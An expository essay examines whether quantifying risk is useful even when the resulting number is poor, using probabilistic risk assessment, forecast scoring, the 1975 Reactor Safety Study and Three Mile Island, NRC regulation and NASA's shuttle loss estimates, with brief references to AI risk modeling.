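# Quantifying AI Risk: Whether the Exercise Is Worth More Than the Number

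## What quantifying a risk involves, and how its benefits can be told apart

Quantifying a risk means expressing a judgment about it as a number, such as the probability that a reactor core melts in a given year or the money a bank should expect to lose to fraud. Engineers have done this since the 1960s, when they began analysing the Minuteman missile, the Boeing 747 and nuclear power plants. Insurers, weather forecasters and some intelligence analysts also put numbers on uncertain events. Researchers have recently started doing the same for artificial intelligence (AI), which has very little accident history to base the numbers on.

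The engineering version is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many industries call quantitative risk assessment. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes the procedure. Analysts first decide which outcomes they want to avoid, such as the loss of a crew. They list the disturbances that could start an accident and draw diagrams of the equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could turn a disturbance into one of those outcomes. (A fault tree, one such diagram, starts from the failure and branches backwards into its possible causes.) Then they estimate the probability of each sequence of events, using operating records where they exist and expert judgment otherwise, and rank the sequences by expected frequency.

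The numbers a risk analysis produces are often poor, and people who defend the practice often admit it. Apostolakis, a firm supporter of PRA, writes that analysts do it to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most, "not to produce a set of numbers". On the website Woody's Perspective, a risk analyst writes more bluntly that believing the numbers is "folly" and that trying to measure is "the source of knowledge". Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly hold, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, that developing a risk model for AI "itself yields valuable insights".

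The claim is that quantifying a risk can be worthwhile even if the resulting number is bad. The exercise can have process benefits, such as finding a hidden assumption, locating a disagreement or changing people's priorities, that don't depend on the number being right. But the claim is very hard to disprove, because its supporters can credit the exercise when the number is good and say the number was never the point when it is bad. Testing the claim requires separating the exercise into its parts.

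### Structure, numbers and accuracy

Quantifying a risk usually involves three things: decomposition, which means splitting a hard estimate into smaller ones and then combining them; writing judgments down as numbers instead of words; and getting an answer close to the truth. An analysis can easily have some of these without the rest. A fault tree with no probabilities on it breaks a risk into parts but doesn't quantify them. A pundit who puts the chance of a coup at 15%, but can't say where the figure came from, has given a number without any decomposition, though it may still be right.

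In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) roughly separate the benefits of mapping a risk from the benefits of putting numbers on it. They argue that even without numbers, a map of how an AI system could lead to harm shows how separate tests of the system fit together, how two capabilities that look tolerable alone might combine, and which step is the bottleneck that a safeguard should target. Numbers then allow comparison with risks in other industries and with a risk threshold, meaning a level of estimated risk above which an activity must stop or become safer. They also make it easier to see where people disagree and who was wrong. For example, a prediction that AI will raise cyber damage tenfold can be proved wrong, while almost any year's figures would fit a prediction of a "significant" rise. The division isn't perfectly clean, because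 Murray and colleagues also credit the unquantified map with finding the largest sources of uncertainty, and it is hard to see how anyone could pick out the largest without at least a rough sense of size.

A process benefit counts in favour of numbers only if the same structured work without them would not have produced it. If a team draws a fault tree, notices that nobody has thought about the backup power supply, and then spends a month estimating probabilities, the discovery is not a benefit of the estimates, because the team made it before estimating anything.

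One of Apostolakis's examples shows how hard this is to apply. Engineers had examined the power units on the space shuttle's orbiter with a qualitative method, listing possible failures and their effects. They identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A PRA then attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list. Narrowing the list to 20 seems to have required numbers, because qualitative ratings can't be added up to show that a few scenarios account for 99% of the probability. It is less clear that finding the two missing scenarios did. The PRA also used different diagrams, and its analysts looked hard at failures that spread from one part to another, which the older method handles badly, so a fault tree without numbers might have caught both.

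*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) also uses failures that tend to occur together to argue for quantifying risk. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each has a 1% chance of failing when called on. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a flood would usually disable both, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail one time in 200. Anyone with a drawing of the basement can notice the flood risk, but it takes arithmetic to learn that it makes losing both pumps fifty times more likely.

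Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched the safety literature for evidence on this comparison and found very little. They separate three claims made for PRA. The strongest is that its total is accurate enough to base decisions on, which they judge false. A weaker claim is that PRA improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers, and they conclude that nobody has scientifically tested this. The weakest is that PRA is of some use. They find this plausible but not much help, because the method is slow and expensive and a safety programme has other things to spend on.

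The case for process benefits depends on the untested claim that quantifying a risk teaches people things. Practitioners feel that it does, but they have no control group to check the feeling against. Rae and colleagues also believe that PRA done well probably helps people design safer systems, but they say they cannot show it. Testing this would mean giving comparable teams the same system, letting only some of them use numbers, and counting the distinct chains of causes that each team found.

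### What a probability means, and how to score one

A probability can mean a long-run frequency, such as a fair die showing a six on one throw in six, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is given what they know. Paté-Cornell uses the die to show why the difference matters. With a fair die, only the next throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the thrower is also unsure of the frequencies, and ordinary statistics generally don't capture that second kind of uncertainty. Analysts of rare or unprecedented events therefore work mostly with degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

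A single degree of belief is nearly impossible to check. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, that is little evidence that her estimate was wrong. A large collection of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance. Most people do worse than they expect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they had picked correctly. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply being right about 99% of the time, they were right 73% of the time.

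But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. In the form that *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes, it is the average squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

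A forecaster gives a strike an 80% chance and it happens, so she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She gives an election upset a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, so she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Her overall score is the average, 0.065. If she had said 50% both times, it would have been 0.25. If she had said 100% both times, it would have been 0.5, because her forecast of the upset would have scored 1.

The original formula, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence. For yes-or-no questions this doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which version each study uses. The ten rain forecasts in Brier's example scored 0.19 on this scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored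 0.42.

Scoring is least useful for the risks people most want to know about. Rae and colleagues point out that forty years without an accident at a plant is negligible evidence for an estimate of one accident in a million years. The plant would have a 99.996% chance of going that long without an accident if the estimate were correct, and still a 96% chance if the true rate were a thousand times higher.

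Researchers can instead check whether different assessors agree. In several benchmark exercises, teams assessed the same industrial plants from the same data, choosing their own methods. Their estimates for the same accident commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and in the extreme case by a factor of a million, so they can't all have been close to the true value.

### Two ways to reach 2%

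Agreement between assessors can also mislead. Suppose two assessors both put the chance of a damaging attack on a city's water supply next year at 2%. Attackers would have to break into the control system and then do real damage. The utility is considering a manual shut-off that would cap the chance of damage after a break-in at 10%.

| | Chance of a break-in | Chance of damage, given a break-in | Risk now | Risk with the shut-off |
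|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 20% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Second assessor | 4% | 50% | 2% | 0.4% |

The shut-off does nothing according to the first assessor's figures but removes four-fifths of the risk according to the second's. Their agreement on 2% hid a disagreement about what to do. Discovering that disagreement is a process benefit because it doesn't require anyone to know the true risk.

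Exposing the assessors' disagreement counts in favour of numbers only to the extent that conversation would have failed to expose it. By talking the steps through, the assessors might have discovered that one of them thought damage unlikely and the other thought it had a 50% chance. They might also have agreed that intruders "might" do damage and moved on. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

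Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, written for reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI catastrophe, asked for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a reviewer took the gap between answers of 5% and 77% as a sign of real disagreement and looked for that disagreement, setting aside the gap's exact size.

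### How a number misleads

Despite these benefits, an assessment can also create false assurance, which is confidence in safety that its evidence does not support. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) find false assurance both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. Numbers can contribute to it in at least four ways.

The most obvious problem is that a total covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. Those who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so their "other" share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics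 with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely, so the structure of an analysis can also give false reassurance.

People also understate their uncertainty. When they are asked for ranges that have a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, their ranges should miss the true value 2% of the time, but across many experiments they missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Calculation can make this much worse. Rae and colleagues once found an estimate that a mechanical containment system would fail with probability 10⁻⁷², based on the assumption that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, have that combined probability. Caveats also get lost when results are passed on. When an analyst reports a risk of one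 in a hundred million per year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct, the audience remembers the figure but not the conditions.

A number can also make an estimate seem more authoritative than it is. Touzet and colleagues, who want more quantification of AI risk, still warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. The procedure behind the figure can have the same effect. Analysts short of data often turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining numerical judgments from specialists. Rae and Alexander (2017) observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that using experts, consulting several of them and combining their views with a formal technique all raise confidence in an analysis, but that confidence may not be justified.

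Finally, people adjust numbers to meet a target. Rae and colleagues describe estimates being "pulled" towards the acceptable side of a limit. Suppose an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and the analysts estimate 0.8. The system passes only if their error is smaller than 0.2 per million hours, and that precision seems unrealistic given the thousandfold gaps in the benchmark exercises. An analyst who knows the limit has to choose values for dozens of uncertain inputs, and can, without being dishonest, choose ones that help the system pass.

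Many of these faults probably also affect assessments in words, as Rae and colleagues acknowledge. A table of "high", "medium" and "low" also omits any scenario that nobody thought of. The harms of quantification, like its benefits, should therefore be judged by comparison with an assessment made without numbers. False precision is easier to blame on numbers than omission is.

### Four questions for every case

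1. **What did the exercise reveal?** A failure path, assumption or disagreement that people had not seen before counts. A figure attached to something they already understood does not.
2. **How accurate was the number?** Where the event is too rare to score, the fallback is to compare independent assessors. Wide disagreement can discredit a method, but agreement can't vindicate it.
3. **What did decision-makers do with it?** They may have fixed something, ignored the result, or taken comfort from it that the evidence didn't justify.
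4. **Would the same work without numbers have done as well?** With almost no controlled comparisons to go on, the answer usually turns on whether the discovery came from drawing the diagram or from doing the arithmetic.

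## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and nuclear regulation

In the first full PRA, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), nuclear engineers estimated how often American reactors would melt down and how much harm would follow. Reviewers attacked its numbers, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew part of its support. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in a kind of accident the study had ranked as important. Defenders of quantification often cite these events as proof that the exercise can be useful even when the number is poor. Some researchers who want similar models for AI also look back to the study, including Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

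### Why regulators turned to probabilities

Until the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, made little use of probabilities. Designers listed "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could survive each one. If the fuel melted anyway, the containment, a nearly leaktight building around the reactor, was expected to keep the radioactivity in. The probability of even the worst accident therefore hardly mattered, because it would hurt nobody outside the plant.

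That argument failed in 1966. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how experts reviewing two large new reactors, in Illinois and New York, realised that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. General Electric, which was building one of them, wanted to make the emergency cooling so dependable that the core would never melt. The AEC largely accepted this but refused to give up on containment. Safety now depended much more on pumps and valves working when needed. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that defenders of reactors now had to admit a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too improbable to worry about.

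Nobody knew how likely a major accident was, however. One contractor told the AEC that there would be no more than one in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figures "fake probabilities". AEC staff still settled on an informal goal of one major accident in a million reactor-years, although checking whether reactors met it would take generations.

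The AEC also had a public relations problem. In 1957 it had published a worst-case study that estimated 3,400 deaths, and an unpublished update in 1965 raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. When a senator asked for the update, the AEC refused but promised a new study that would include probabilities. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. The commissioners expected a reassuring answer and gave full approval only in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little of the detailed analysis by then, offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects.

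### How an event tree and a fault tree work

Rasmussen's team began with fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for a missile programme. NASA had also tried them, but was moving away from them as the nuclear industry took them up. Fault trees were good at showing how one system could fail, but poor at tracing an accident through several systems that affect one another, so the team added event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow what happens next.

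An invented plant shows how the two fit together. About once a year, the pumps that normally carry heat away from the reactor stop. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so something else has to cool it. The event tree consists of three questions, in order. Do the backup pumps deliver water? If they don't, can the operators get emergency water into the reactor? If the core melts, does the containment hold? In this example, emergency water fails one time in 50, and the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten.

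A fault tree supplies the missing probability, which is the chance that the backup pumps deliver nothing. There are two of them and either is enough, so both have to fail. The tree shows this with an "and" gate. As in the earlier example of two pumps, independent failures at 1% each would disable both one time in 10,000. But the same maintenance crew tests both lines on the same morning, and might forget to reopen the valves afterwards. Suppose this leaves both lines blocked one time in 1,000. The blocked valves enter the tree through an "or" gate, because the water fails to arrive if both pumps break or if the valves are shut. The total is about 0.0001 + 0.001, or 0.0011. Putting that figure into the event tree gives four possible endings:

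| Backup pumps | Emergency water | Containment | Result | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | About once a year |
| Fail (0.0011) | Works (0.98) | Not needed | Core safe | Once in 930 years |
| Fail (0.0011) | Fails (0.02) | Holds (0.9) | Core melts, little escapes | Once in 50,500 years |
| Fail (0.0011) | Fails (0.02) | Fails (0.1) | Core melts, large release | Once in 455,000 years |

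Altogether, the core melts about once in 45,000 years. Without the shut valves, it would melt once in 500,000 years. Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure because one event disables several parts that should back each other up. A manager could learn from the arithmetic that a third pump tested by the same crew would barely help, while a reliable check on the valves would remove about 91% of the risk. Leaving out common causes can also easily produce a figure like one in 400 trillion. At a West German reactor, a single defect had disabled the relays that should have triggered the shutdown.

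The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over from the AEC as regulator in January 1975 and published the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. The study applied this procedure to thousands of accident paths at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. A few hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to show how often most parts failed, so the team borrowed failure rates from other facilities, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical works. Most of these rates could be wrong by a factor of three or ten in either direction, and the team used a computer to combine the uncertainties. The team then calculated the harm from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. The work took three years and cost about four million dollars.

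### The estimate and the meteorite

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Across the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The estimate in the 1974 draft was one in 17,000, nearly sixty times the one in a million that regulators had in mind. Wellock writes that it "broke the spell" of the older figure. The team also calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because little radioactivity would get out. By these estimates, meltdowns were more likely than regulators had believed but much milder than critics had concluded from the AEC's earlier studies.

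The executive summary gave the public mostly the reassuring findings. It included the one-in-20,000 figure, but its opening pages compared reactors with other dangers. They put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. They also put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner interested in the study's publicity value, had added the section that grew into this summary.

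The comparison had two weaknesses. First, its graphs counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the team's own figures implied 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in all. Those cancers appeared elsewhere in the summary, and a footnote explained the omission, but a reader who looked only at the graphs would have missed them. Second, the summary compared car and plane crashes, which can be counted, with reactor accidents that had not yet happened. It said the reactor probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way.

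### The Lewis review and the partial withdrawal

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they called the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had "greatly understated" its uncertainty.

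One calculation particularly annoyed the reviewers. The team needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. If each fails one time in 10,000 and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred takes all three rods with it, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". Nothing showed that the true figure lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and an ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers preferred to report a range where the data could not support a single figure.

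Lewis and colleagues cited a later analysis by NRC staff, who knew of one complete shutdown system found broken during a test in 659 reactor-years of operation. From this, the reviewers calculated a chance of failure of about six in 100,000 each time the system was needed, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that the study's error was far smaller than the gap between General Electric's figure and everyone else's. Rasmussen's team also reported that its estimates for whole systems closely matched operating experience wherever such experience existed.

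The reviewers also complained that Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 more without allowing for the differences between them. For example, many reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one part of Peach Bottom's calculated risk by a factor of ten. The reviewers doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to the risk as the team believed. They also found the report so hard to follow that other experts could barely check it. This last complaint weakens a common defence of quantification, which is that numbers let outsiders see and challenge an analyst's assumptions, because outsiders must first be able to find those assumptions in the report.

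The nuclear industry's response shows how little anyone could say about the total risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on earlier reviews for the electricity industry, estimated that the study's average was most likely twelve times too high and that its error ranges were thirteen times too narrow. Both sides agreed that the study team had been overconfident, but not on whether its estimate was too high or too low. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen also accepted the criticism about uncertainty.

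In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that had done most to reassure the public, and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, also quotes the commissioners as no longer considering the overall risk estimate reliable. The commissioners still thought the study offered important insights, although newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned it.

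### Three Mile Island and the warning about small leaks

Regulation had centred on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The best-remembered finding of Rasmussen's team was that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that force a reactor to shut down) contributed more to the risk.

A small leak can be harder to handle than a large one. When a big pipe breaks, the pressure falls at once and automatic pumps can pour in large volumes of water. A small leak leaves the pressure high, so the plant needs other pumps that can push water in against that pressure, and the operators have more to do.

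Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that helped cool the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down, but a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. They turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The accident began as a transient, became a small leak, and ended in a meltdown because of human error. The containment kept in most of the radioactivity.

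A 2011 NRC blog post, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". That is a fair account of its reputation, but one accident is limited evidence for its ranking, because small leaks, transients and human error together cover most of what can go wrong in a reactor other than a large pipe break. The accident also matched the study's analysis only loosely. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), the NRC's own history of the study, acknowledges that the team had analysed a different reactor design and had not foreseen operators turning off pumps because they misread an instrument. Still, someone who had read the study would have been much less surprised by the accident than someone who expected a large pipe break to cause the first meltdown.

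In the debate that began in 1966, General Electric had already argued that the AEC's list of credible accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Rasmussen's team added an assessment of their relative importance, which did depend on numbers. Suppose that large breaks happen once in 10,000 reactor-years and small leaks once in 1,000, and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Small leaks then cause ten times as many meltdowns. The diagrams alone wouldn't show this, because the two event trees might look almost identical. But the estimates don't have to be very accurate. If the cooling really fails one time in ten, both kinds of meltdown become ten times more likely and the ranking stays the same.

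This is good evidence that rough numbers can set priorities, but much weaker evidence that they changed any before the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues wrote in September 1978, six months before the accident, that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were giving small leaks, transients and human error enough attention. Saul Levine, who had managed the study and later became the NRC's research director, had tried to start work on its gaps, but most of the new studies, including one on human reliability, began only around the time of the accident.

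People did act on one narrower finding. The largest contributor to the chance of a core melt at Surry's type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which should let water flow in only one direction. By the time of the Lewis review, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. This fix was much easier than changing a regulator's priorities, and it may be the study's clearest safety benefit before Three Mile Island.

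People also ignored a warning that contained no probabilities. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and operators mistakenly cut off the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the manufacturer had written a memo about the error 13 months before the accident, urging clear instructions for operators. His warning came from looking closely at one near miss and was more specific than anything in WASH-1400, but no new instructions followed.

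### "Risk-informed" regulation

After the accident, the NRC gradually built PRA into its work. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all normal and backup AC power, known as a station blackout, as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Meanwhile, the industry used similar methods to argue that new rules were unnecessary. Bartel describes a programme, part of an effort to prevent regulation of severe accidents, that concluded in 1984 that such accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had predicted.

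In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. It told staff to use PRA in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", the older practice of requiring plants to survive a set list of accidents. It also kept its policy of defence in depth, under which a plant has several different layers of protection in case one fails.

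The best-known number in this system is 10⁻⁴, or one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC adopted it as a benchmark after setting its first formal safety goals in 1986. The benchmark is twice as high as WASH-1400's estimate for core melt, a slightly narrower term than core damage. Together, 100 reactors that just met it would have about one case of core damage a century.

Under a 1998 guide, the NRC applies the benchmark when a plant's owner wants to change its licence. If the change would raise the calculated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year, the NRC treats the increase as very small. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year, the owner also has to show that the plant's total frequency stays below one in 10,000 per year. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

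Suppose an owner wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for two weeks of repairs, and calculates that this would increase the risk by one in two million per year. The request meets the numerical criteria, but the owner still has to show that the plant would keep enough layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and that someone will monitor the effects. The NRC calls this a "risk-informed" decision. In a 1999 policy paper, the commissioners defined a "risk-based" decision as one that relies only on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and rejected that approach.

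The distinction gives some protection against false assurance. If the analysts have missed a common cause, the generator may matter far more than they calculated, and a separate requirement for several layers of protection might still save the plant. But a regulator can call a decision risk-informed while in practice basing it on the number alone, and an owner whose total is just over 10⁻⁴ has a strong reason to look for more favorable assumptions. Using PRA to compare a plant before and after a change relies less on the absolute total, which the Lewis reviewers distrusted most. They had suggested that where data were poor, analysts should use the trees to map possible accidents "without pressure to quantify" what they could not.

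### Predictions against the world record

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for a crude test of the core-melt estimate. WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one in that time. Five large power reactors have had core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

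| What is counted | Record so far | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Separate accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Melted cores in the United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| WASH-1400's estimate | – | 1 in 20,000 (range 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000) |

All three observed rates are higher than the estimate, but with so few accidents, chance could explain much of the gap. If the estimate were exactly right for every reactor, there would still have been about an 8% chance of three or more accidents worldwide by now, and about a 22% chance of at least one in the United States. The observed rate also depends on the date of the count. Just after Fukushima, with about 14,000 reactor-years on record, the rate of melted cores was closer to one in 3,000.

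Defenders of PRA have good reasons to call the comparison unfair. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design, without a Western-style containment. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause, and the site was exposed to tsunamis. Operators and regulators have made changes after each accident, so an average over sixty years is a poor guide to the risk at a plant running today. The team warned against extending its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because it expected safety to improve, which would make its estimate too high.

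But critics can answer most of these points. Three Mile Island was an American reactor, and it melted within those five years. The United States accumulated fewer than 500 reactor-years in that time, so on the study's estimate the chance of a meltdown was at most 2.5%. Fukushima's cause is also a weak reason to set it aside. The melted reactors there belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom. Their emergency power worked after the earthquake until the tsunami disabled it at several reactors together, which is the kind of common-cause failure that PRA should catch. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and floods and judged that they added little to the risk. The executive summary also called it unlikely that the team had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the total. People living near a reactor care whether it melts, whatever the cause, and they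 can't learn how likely that is from an estimate that covers only the causes the team modelled well.

Four years after Fukushima, Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, still called the study's frequencies "more or less right." Bartel reports that he also said the team had not missed any important accident sequences. His view of the frequencies is reasonable for American plants if "more or less" allows for an error of several times. His claim about accident sequences is harder to accept for reactors in general, because the team gave so little weight to events like the one at Fukushima.

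The worldwide accident record is much less consistent with the figure that WASH-1400 replaced than with the study's own estimate. If meltdowns happened once in a million reactor-years, the chance of seeing at least one by now would be about 2%, and three separate accidents would be almost impossible. The study's estimate may have been several times too low, but the regulators' old assumption was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. This complicates the claim that the exercise was worth more than the number. The study's ranking of accidents could be right even if its total was far off, but its finding that meltdowns were much more likely than regulators believed depended on the total being roughly right. If Rasmussen's team had made the same independence assumptions as General Electric, it might have confirmed the expected figure of one in a million.

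## NASA's estimates of losing a space shuttle

The space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and everyone on board died on two of the flights. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, and Columbia on its return to Earth in February 2003. At different times NASA, the US space agency, declined to calculate the chance of such a loss, quoted a figure that nobody had calculated, and paid for PRAs much like Rasmussen's. The shuttle's history therefore allows a rough comparison of these approaches on a single vehicle.

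### Apollo and the lists of critical parts

Engineers often repeat a story that someone calculated early in the Apollo programme that astronauts had less than a 5% chance of landing on the Moon and getting home, and that NASA was so discouraged it gave up on such calculations. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, support the outline of the story but give no percentage in their account of Apollo. They write that NASA at first accepted quantitative risk analysis but turned away from it after the estimates for some missions came out far too pessimistic.

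The analysts didn't know how often each subsystem would fail, so they understandably entered deliberately cautious figures instead of their best estimates. This was a mistake because the overestimates compound when the figures are combined. Suppose a mission depends on 100 parts, each of which actually fails one time in 1,000. The mission succeeds about 90% of the time. If the analysts assume that each part fails one time in 100, the calculated chance of success falls to 37%. If they assume three times in 100, it falls to 5%.

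This suggests that a bad number can do harm even when the work behind it is useful. The Apollo analysts had done that work, but their obviously wrong totals discredited the method, and NASA lost whatever it might have learned from using it again.

NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, the qualitative method engineers had used on the orbiter's power units. The engineers kept a Critical Items List of dangerous failures they couldn't eliminate through design. A "Criticality 1" part could destroy the shuttle if it alone failed, while a "Criticality 1R" part had one backup.

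These grades reflect how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. A Criticality 1 part that almost never fails can be less dangerous than several unreliable parts that back each other up and tend to fail together. After Challenger, NASA and its contractors reviewed the whole analysis, and the list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. The longer list was probably more complete, but a manager with a limited budget couldn't use it to decide where to start. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues acknowledge in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA's qualitative methods made it difficult to rank the shuttle's risks and impossible to add them up.

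### The managers' 1 in 100,000

Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that within a few years of giving up the calculations, people at NASA were casually citing failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, compared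 with 22% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

Feynman found something like a justification for NASA's estimates in a 1985 NASA safety document, written for a planned mission with a plutonium power supply. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had assessed the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters using the past record of such rockets, which showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He believed that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had been unmanned. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

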